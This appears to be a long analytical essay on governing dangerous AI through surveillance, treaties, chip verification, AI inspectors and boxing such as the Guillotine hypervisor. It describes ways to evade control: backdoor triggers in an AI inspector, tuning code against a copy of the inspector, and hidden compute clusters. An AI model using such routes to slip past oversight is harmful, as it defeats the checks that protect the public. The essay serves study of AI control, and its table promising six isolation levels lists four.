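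An AI police force would presumably score people and organisations in a similar way, using their chip purchases, electricity bills, recruitment and messages, and raise an alert when a score passed a threshold. Forecasting software of this kind learns from past cases. There are thousands of burglaries to learn from, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence in secret, so the designers would have to guess the warning signs or train the software on substitutes such as chip smuggling.

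### False alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that the police monitor 1,000,000 users of powerful computers, of whom 10 are breaking the law. The software raises an alert on 99% of violators and, by mistake, on 1% of everyone else. It will produce about 10 true alerts (99% of 10 is 9.9) and about 10,000 false ones (1% of 999,990). Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

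P(violator | alert) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b is the share of violators in the population (0.00001), d is the detection rate (0.99) and f is the false alarm rate (0.01). About one alert in a thousand (0.1%) identifies a real violator. If each case takes an investigator a week, checking all the alerts will take about 200 people a year of work each.

The police can improve the odds by running further checks on everyone who triggers an alert, or by watching fewer people. The table assumes that each extra check is as accurate as the first and that the checks' errors are independent. Its last row assumes that all ten violators are among the 1,000 largest users.

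| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Chance that no violator escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users, one check | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 users, two checks | 9.8 | 100 | 9% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 users, three checks | 9.7 | 1 | 91% | 74% |
| 1,000 largest users, one check | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% | 90% |

Three checks nearly eliminate false alarms, but they also raise the chance of missing a violator from about one in ten to about one in four. That would be an excellent trade-off for burglary, but a bad one if a single hidden project could end in catastrophe. These figures also assume that the checks make errors independently, which is optimistic, since whatever made an innocent researcher look suspicious the first time will often do so again. Watching only the largest users works well until violators learn to stay small or spread their work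 over many accounts.

A more frightened society will tolerate arresting more innocent people. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can easily make a nuclear bomb and a few great cities have already been destroyed. He thinks the public there would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The single check above would catch about a thousand innocent people for every violator, ten times as many as in Bostrom's extreme case, and the public would have to support it before any disaster had happened.

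### How well predictive policing has worked

The first results with street crime looked promising. Police in Atlanta tried the PredPol software in two zones in 2013. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while it rose in zones without the software. Mohler and colleagues ran randomised trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. According to the R Street review, their software outperformed human analysts' maps and modestly reduced crime, but several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

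The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* describes a more independent randomised trial, which police in Shreveport, Louisiana, began in 2012. Some districts used forecasts of property crime for block-sized areas, while others used ordinary policing of known hot spots. The R Street review says the evaluators found no meaningful drop in property crime.

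The worst figures come from Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) gives a success rate of 0.1% for burglary predictions by Geolitica, formerly PredPol. The full analysis, republished in Hackernoon's *It Turns Out That Predictive Policing Software Is Pretty Terrible* (2025), found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched a reported crime. A police captain told The Markup that the department had hardly used the software, if at all.

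That neglect made the measurement possible. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that if an officer visits a predicted location and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the software was wrong or the officer scared the burglar away. AI police would face a severe version of this problem. If they raid a laboratory and find a half-finished system, there may be no way to settle whether the system was harmless, as its developers will say, or the raid prevented a catastrophe, as the police will say. The police would rarely learn whether they were right, so they would find it hard to improve their predictions.

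A British system for predicting serious violence scored in the high 70s in early tests. Futurism reports that it later scored less than 20% for gun and knife violence, and that the police abandoned it.

Newer evidence also suggests that people may review the alerts poorly. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) studied how well officers in England and Wales predicted which cases would lead to serious further abuse. After correcting for the effect a prediction can have on what happens next, they found that the officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance. More skilled officers improved their predictions with information that the official questionnaire missed, but less skilled officers used such information in ways that made theirs worse. Human review may therefore not reduce 10,000 false alerts to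 a manageable number.

Officers also do not always check AI output. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026) reports that a British force relied on false information from the AI assistant Copilot about football fans, including a match that never took place, and that senior officers repeated it to Members of Parliament. Wilding and Burgess's investigation *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (2026) describes a database on nearly half a million people in Bristol that combined police intelligence with housing status, mental health records and enrolment in parenting courses.

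AI police could be better at finding large AI projects than Geolitica was at predicting street crime. A burglar needs very little equipment, whereas a large AI project needs chips, power and staff, all of which leave traces. But as one speaker stressed at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), effective predictive policing needs a well-run intervention as well as an accurate forecast. In Turchin's plan, the police may have to intervene in a country that does not accept their authority.

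### Misjudgement, blind spots and corruption

Turchin accepts that a state which overestimates its advantage could start a world war. He proposes that the state gather information first and act only if it can verify its lead. This helps, but spying on the scale required is hard to hide, and opponents who discover it will infer that the state is preparing to act. The proposal also requires leaders who, after years of secret preparation, would accept a finding that their lead is too small.

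A second weakness is that highly centralised systems, as Turchin notes, often have a blind spot at their own centre, which here would be the agency that runs the police. This agency would have the best computers, the best data and legal cover for secret work, and the fourth step might allow it to continue AI research after everyone else had stopped. It would therefore be one of the most likely places for a dangerous AI to appear, but the police would be least likely to search it. Turchin suggests replacing the centre with a horizontal network or with transparency for all.

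Existing surveillance systems show both the problem and the difficulty of his proposed solution. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments and police forces in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It finds that centralised systems under executive control often escape formal oversight. Russia's law on biometric data, for example, exempts intelligence and law enforcement. But decentralised systems escape it too. In the American network of number-plate cameras run by the company Flock Safety, responsibility is spread among the company, the police, businesses and residents' associations, so it is unclear who is accountable for abuse.

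Corruption is a further danger. Turchin warns that a government can become a "mafia-state" whose officials care mainly about staying in power and making money soon. Such officials would have little interest in risks decades away and many other uses for a system that monitors everyone. The Moscow metro introduced its facial recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Cushing and Masnick, in *predictive policing*, cite a 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

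Bostrom proposes building the safeguards into the system. Several independent parties would have to give permission before it could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision, with identities removed where possible. He believes such a system could be effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

The record of safeguards so far is mixed. The Israeli army says its analysts check the targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender against international law. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, the analysts spent 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. Amsterdam shut down a program for detecting welfare fraud after audits found bias in it, the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. The city published its test results,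 worked with outside evaluators and had no reason to fear a foreign rival if it stopped. None of these conditions would hold for a secret agency trying to prevent the end of the world.

Some people in the field object even to discussing such plans because they fear that talk of draconian surveillance will discredit AI safety work and alienate the developers whose cooperation it needs. Turchin and Denkenberger list bad publicity for beneficial AI projects among the effects of militarisation. Turchin could reply that analysing a plan is not endorsing it, and that governments may pursue one like this whether or not researchers write about it. That is fair, but a reader who remembers only the phrase "our only chance" will think he endorses the plan.

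### Preventive policing against the risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom gives the best-known general case for policing of this kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that these few make up more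 than one person in a million, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Threats of punishment will not deter them, so the police have to stop them before they act. Bostrom calls this preventive policing and argues that, combined with effective global governance, it would stabilise most such vulnerabilities. He adds that, in theory, one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for this purpose. This is close to Turchin's plan, but Bostrom does not recommend it and gives no overall verdict on surveillance.

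Bostrom's argument for preventive policing applies only partly to AI. It mainly addresses technologies that small groups can use to cause mass destruction. He puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, in which a few powerful actors have reasons to take risks that harm everyone. He doubts that domestic surveillance helps in such cases and thinks it might well worsen conflict between states. As long as dangerous AI requires enormous computers, watching every citizen is mostly irrelevant, because governments and large companies are the most likely to build it. The case for mass surveillance becomes stronger if the cost of building such an AI falls far enough for a small group to afford it.

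Bostrom also argues that the system would have to be built in advance, and perhaps kept on standby, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He admits that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", since a bad government could switch the system on. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more reckless one begun in a crisis.

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could be used to justify a world government, and that such a government may be a greater threat than whatever it was supposed to prevent. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes his chapter from a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, where he estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

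In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes tend to fail when power passes to new leaders. As long as free countries exist, a regime must either let its future leaders have contact with them or fall behind, and that contact weakens the leaders' belief in the system. A world government would have no rivals and could close itself off completely. Caplan therefore sees the two great dangers as movement towards world government and any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession. Turchin's plan would deliberately move towards world government, whereas policing by treaty would at least leave other states in existence.

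AI may supply the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and suppress any uprising. Past dictators needed thousands of soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a highly centralised AI police force that could reliably suppress all resistance. He suggests that such a force, together with robots that replaced human workers, might remove the practical restraints that keep rulers from killing much of their population.

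Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. In 2008 Caplan doubted that AI was a greater threat to his life than air travel, and anyone who believes this will find AI police absurd. Someone who expects a long series of projects, each with a 2% risk, will note that the total risk passes Caplan's 5% estimate for lasting tyranny with the third project. But his estimate is for the world as a whole, and the chance of lasting tyranny must be much higher in a world where one state has conquered the rest and watches everybody. Turchin himself reports that Bostrom has classed a global totalitarian government as an existential risk. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the catastrophes that the police prevent against the war that might install them and the regime that might follow, but nobody has good numbers for any of these.

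It is also hard to reduce both dangers at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* notes that protecting against terrorists and against the gradual spread of surveillance can require seemingly contradictory measures. A narrower AI does not resolve this conflict, because even a weak AI can serve a tyrant well. Sania and colleagues found that authoritarian use does not depend on highly capable models. The police system in Xinjiang, in western China, gathers its data with advanced computer vision, but investigators say it uses simple rules to select people for detention.

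## AI inspectors under an agreement between states

States could also set up AI police by agreement, without one state first conquering the others. Each would open its computers to inspection in return for the right to inspect the others'. Two plans set out such an agreement in detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, argues for Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China slow down together. People keep the final say over enforcement under the treaty, and until about 2040 under Plan A. Limited AI could help them find chips, work out what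 the chips are doing and check code that foreign officials are not allowed to read.

Both plans police chips because chips are much easier to count than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising points for checking on developers, since frontier AI requires it. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and ASML is the only company that builds a machine the factories need.

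### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. They measure computation in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and hardware in units of the H100, an NVIDIA chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
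|---|---|
| Training a model with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Owner must keep it in a registered, monitored facility |

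The authors describe all these numbers as guesses. The ban starts at a low level, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but training new ones on that scale would require a special exemption, for example for self-driving cars or medicine. The low limit leaves a margin in case better methods make small training runs more dangerous.

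Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed, because somebody might repair it. The authors expect the search to go quickly at first and then slow down. Officials would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but the smallest would take two years.

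The inspection rules draw on older treaties. AMC Insights (2026) analyzed past agreements and found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while 47.4% of multilateral ones use inspectors from an institution. The MIRI draft combines the two methods. An international technical body would keep the registers and coordinate the monitoring, but the United States and China would also run their own checks and receive all of the body's information.

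If someone reports a secret site, the coalition can order a "challenge inspection". The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the order needs a unanimous vote of the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. The same draft lets any member with credible evidence of a violation take forcible action without a vote. This is a strange combination, because a suspicious government could find it easier to attack a site than to inspect it.

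### Plan A

The MIRI proposal would hold AI roughly where it is, potentially for decades, while Plan A would let it advance slowly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo lists four principles for Plan A. The two countries would forbid rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI automates AI research. Their companies would publish almost everything about how they train models. Many companies and countries would have access to AI of about the same quality. The process would also be reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, neither side could gain an advantage from the chips it had accumulated.

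Under the last principle, each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or build its own data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Otherwise the agreement would work much like the treaty. Both countries would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

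Alexander gives several reasons for not simply freezing AI for fifty years. Treaties break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked for barely two years. Hidden chips and better methods would also make cheating easier over time. The plan therefore has an end point, around 2040. Once people were certain that their AI systems were fully aligned, they would give those systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear war and a breakdown of the deal, while human governments kept making everyday policy. Kokotajlo's team gives anything like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he thinks that even the plan would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

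### How quickly a hidden cluster could break the rules

Suppose a government hides some chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is about 40% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run requires C operations and the government has n chips that each work at speed r, the run takes

T = C / (n × r × 3^y)

where y is the number of years of progress in algorithms. The factor of three comes from a historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The table applies the formula to the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The last column gives the time to train an equally capable model three years later, when the same result takes 27 times less computation.

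| Hidden chips | Power for the chips alone | Time today | Time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 2.9 days | 2.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 100 | 70 kW | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | 67 days |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 79 years | 2.9 years |

The treaty proposal assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and better use of the chips, so its times are shorter, at 11.7 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16.

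On today's figures, hidden clusters look manageable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need a month to reach the limit, which leaves some time for a tip-off and an inspection. Sixteen chips draw about as much power as a home electric-car charger, but they would need five years to reach the limit.

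After three years of progress, the 1,000 chips could finish the run in 26 hours. The treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so the run could end before the government replied. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to cut its limit by a factor of 27, from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip. It would then be policing individual computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

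Passing the limit does not by itself produce a superintelligence. If a dangerous system required 10^27 operations with today's methods (a figure chosen only for illustration), 1,000 hidden chips would take 79 years to train it. But at the same rate of progress, a training run started three years from now would take under three years, and one started six years from now would take 40 days. A wide margin between the limit and the dangerous level therefore only delays the problem by a few years.

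The trend may not continue. If restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times, three years of progress would shorten the month-long run to about nine days instead of one. But progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a small hidden cluster would benefit much less than the table suggests.

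The two plans also differ on how dangerous hidden chips would be. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to exceed the treaty's limit in under five hours. That risk is tolerable under Plan A, because legal projects could also advance and would have far more chips, but not under a treaty that stops everyone from advancing, because the secret project would have no competition.

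Policing chips therefore works for only a few years unless somebody also slows the spread of better algorithms. The MIRI draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This monitoring brings back part of the danger of tyranny that comes with AI police, since officials would watch what people think about as well as what they own.

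Kokotajlo prefers openness, partly because restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. A critic in the same discussion replied that published research could give everyone an algorithm that runs on modest hardware. The critic wanted Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, with the results kept secret from everybody else. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could run it without the other noticing. The inspectors' most important job may be to notice when somebody is close to finding such an algorithm, because neither openness nor secrecy helps much once it exists.

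### What the AI would do

The most straightforward job is to sort evidence about where chips are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that a country can use alone from those that require access to another country's sites or special hardware. Satellite images belong to the first group, so this work could begin before anyone signed a treaty. An image classifier could scan a whole country for the substations, cooling equipment and heat that indicate a large data centre, and a second program could compare each site's power consumption with what its owner says it makes. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter in case it conceals a data centre. AI could rank the smelters for inspection, starting with those that use much more electricity than their metal output explains.

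Trade records are more useful for small clusters, which satellites cannot see. A program could match the serial numbers in sales records against the registers and list the chips that nobody has declared. This needs very little intelligence. But sales records miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. For declared sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends sending people to count the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave, a low-tech method that could start immediately.

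Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The treaty would allow people to run existing models (called inference) but not to train large new ones. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than inference did, so a classifier could distinguish the two from network traffic and power use. Slow cables between the chips would also make large-scale training impractical. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because the model spends much of its training generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

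Inference may also become dangerous by itself. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much through inference alone. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of the work at leading laboratories. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is only running existing models would still have to check whether those models are developing better ones.

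A more exact method is to check the work by repeating it. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how this could work:

1. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. They calculate a fingerprint of all the data that passes, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data later.
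2. The operator keeps the data and declares what the chips were doing.
3. An auditor picks some of the records at random.
4. The operator sends those records to an isolated facility, where the fingerprints confirm that they are genuine.
5. Computers in the facility repeat the declared work and compare the results.

Random checks can be surprisingly effective. A declared data centre with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in 2.9 days, or about 0.8% of a year's work. If auditors repeat k random samples from that year, and a check always exposes forbidden work, the chance that they catch the run is

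P = 1 − (1 − 0.008)^k

Checking 100 samples would detect the forbidden run 55% of the time, 300 about 91%, and 580 about 99%. Spreading the run over the whole year would not help the cheater, because the forbidden share would stay the same.

A training run can stay inside a data centre and send almost nothing through the outer cables, so auditors must also account for how every chip's time is used. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outer cables would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Taps between the chips inside have to handle much more traffic and would probably need to be introduced gradually.

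The most ambitious job for AI inspectors is to read secret code. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose inspectors that would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project obeys the rules. Operators can erase an AI inspector's memory after each visit, which they cannot do with a human. *Auditor in a box*, a LessWrong post, extends the idea to any situation where two parties would normally need a trusted third person. An article in Lawfare describes a related cryptographic approach, in which one country runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to another that the result is correct without revealing the data.

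The programs that sort images and sales records are limited because they are narrow AI. An inspector that reads unfamiliar code needs broad ability, probably that of a good programmer, so it would have to be limited by confinement, with no network connection, no lasting memory and only one permitted kind of answer.

Tests so far cover only parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a pilot it is building, which combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of NVIDIA chips. A treaty would have to cover data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. The website Sify reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and Chinese weapons laboratories built an AI that can tell whether a sealed nuclear warhead is real without revealing its design. This is the closest anyone has announced to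 an AI arms inspector, but a demonstration by the country that owns the warheads is little evidence that a rival would accept the result. Warheads are also easier to inspect than software, because developers change code every day while the physics of a warhead stays the same.

### How rivals could trust the same inspector

Cold War inspectors could rely on physical differences. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors used neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how Americans waited outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a forbidden missile. Yet in decades of talks, the two countries never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, because each feared that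 the other's spies had tampered with it.

Cankaya proposes doing without a shared chip. Each country repeats the sampled work on a computer it trusts, inside the isolated facility, and the two compare their results. If the results differ, either somebody has cheated or a machine is faulty, and both countries know they have to investigate.

An AI inspector would need further precautions. Both countries could examine the model, agree on a fingerprint for the exact version, and check before each visit that the machine contains that version and nothing else. They could also test it on practice projects that neither country had shown to the model's builders, including some with planted violations. But these checks and tests would not rule out a hidden trigger. Whoever trains the model could teach it to approve any program containing a certain harmless-looking phrase, and examining the billions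 of numbers inside a neural network would probably not reveal it.

Openness also helps a government that wants to cheat, because it can test its own code on a copy of the inspector, rewrite the code until the copy approves it, and only then invite the real inspector in. Scher and colleagues point out that people can fairly easily find inputs that make today's leading models break their developers' rules. The visiting country could respond by bringing a second model that the host has never seen. The host would then worry that this model was designed for spying, so it would have to control everything that came out of the room.

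A yes-or-no verdict makes it much easier to control what an inspection reveals. It contains at most one bit of information, so twenty inspections a year could reveal no more than twenty bits, while a single page of written findings could give away a valuable method. But if the verdict is "no", the accused government will say that the machine made a mistake, and the accuser cannot prove otherwise without showing people the code. A bare verdict can reassure two governments that already believe each other is honest, or give them grounds for a closer look, but it would hardly justify sanctions.

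In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that even with perfect devices, Plan A would require governments to trust the original declarations of chips, the rules of evidence, the bodies that settle disputes and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The plan's supporters could answer that nuclear treaties needed the same kinds of trust and worked reasonably well for years. But those treaties covered weapons that took years to build, so inspectors' mistakes were rarely urgent.

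### Sanctions, force and threatened sabotage

If the coalition finds a violation, the MIRI draft allows it to demand more monitoring, confiscate chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military strikes against the hardware. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the danger was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft cites precedents such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

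These precedents involve strong countries attacking a weaker one. It is hard to imagine China accepting an American strike on a Chinese data centre as lawful under a treaty, or the reverse. Sanctions have a mixed record too. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear weapons to a few states, and built a bomb despite sanctions. *Who watches the watchers* argues that India, which never joined the NPT, rejected it as discriminatory and gained standing by building its own weapon, which taught other countries that unequal rules are worth defying. The MIRI draft could provoke the same reaction, since it initially gives all the vetoes to two states.

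A country could also leave legally by giving a year's notice and then surrendering or disabling its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave in order to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, so this rule would mainly help the other countries recognize when to worry. Plan A's kill switches would work faster because they require no cooperation when they are used. But they would be an obvious target for hackers, and a government that feared an attack might press its switch early.

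Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think deterrence could work even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Since each state expects this, none has much reason to try. The three argue that data centres are so vulnerable that something like this already exists. They recommend making it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and using the AI inspectors described above.

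The idea's advantage is that it doesn't rely on anyone's good faith. Its main weakness is that a rival might not notice a decisive training run or an important new algorithm until it was too late, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. This problem could become serious, because a run like the 26-hour one on 1,000 hidden chips leaves almost no time to detect it, let alone sabotage it. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to bury their data centres or spread them over many sites, which makes the next run harder to see. And sabotage mostly just delays a project, since the engineers keep their knowledge and can start again with new chips.

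The other problem is that a state would have to sabotage a rival's project before it was finished, using intelligence that might be wrong, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate for an attack that has already happened. Nobody has agreed how much progress would justify sabotage, and a government that believed superintelligence was months away could feel obliged to start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The treaty's rules on force carry the same risk, but inspections would at least give governments better evidence and a reason to wait for it.

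### Diplomacy in late 2026

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in a June working paper for the Hoover Institution that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Some influential companies were arguing for a different approach. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), released in May, called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. On that view, an agreement that let China catch up, as Plan A deliberately would, is dangerous in itself.

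The two governments have begun to talk since then. After a September summit, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this promise.

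In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, Andy Burnham called for all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. AI inspectors could one day help with the independent checks, but the compact is still only a proposal.

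Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on advanced systems and advance notice of large training runs. The autumn's talks have produced the channel and something close to the declaration. The confidential reports would be the first step to give inspectors anything to check. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects regulating American companies to slow China down too, because much of China's progress builds on American work.

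## Boxing other developers' AI: commercial services and active boxing

Treaties and regulations oblige developers to take safety measures. A company might instead sell them measures they want. Boxing is usually a local solution, but it would come close to a global one if a provider offered secure computing facilities, monitoring and emergency shutdown to any developer, and nearly every developer bought them.

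Turchin and colleagues call this "AI Safety as a service" and list it among five approaches they think could spread worldwide most safely. The provider would adapt its tools to each customer's system, train the customer's staff and offer support afterwards. They compare the business to the antivirus industry.

The comparison with antivirus companies works well for shared learning. When an antivirus company finds a new virus on one customer's computer, it sends all its other customers a way to recognise it. A boxing provider that found a weakness in one customer's box could likewise fix every other box, whereas competing laboratories have little reason to warn each other so quickly.

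Unlike antivirus software, which protects the buyer from other people's programs, a box mainly protects other people from the buyer's program. Developers may therefore not buy one until they are required to, just as few factory owners install chimney filters voluntarily. Antivirus companies also tend to learn about a new virus from its first victims, but a boxing service might not have time to learn this way, because an escaped superintelligence could harm everyone at once.

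### A box that regulators could certify

Researchers have worked on AI boxes for about a decade. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for container software that AI researchers could use to study intelligent programs safely. The wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists the usual measures, which include denying the AI control of any machinery, restricting what passes between it and people, resetting its memory, and surrounding it with a virtual world where bad intentions would appear first.

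*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a box that a regulator could certify. The box is a kind of hypervisor, which is software that runs other programs in isolation and controls what they can reach. An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, so a clever program might learn something about the hypervisor. Guillotine would run on separate processor cores from the AI, with separate memory. It could pause the AI and read the AI's memory, but the AI could not read Guillotine's memory, add new code to itself while running, or use a network or disk without going through Guillotine.

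The box has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Standard | It works under the normal restrictions |
| Probation | The operators restrict its inputs or outputs, or record more of what it does |
| Severed | It loses all outside contact but stays on so that the operators can examine it |
| Offline | The operators cut the power and disconnect the cables |
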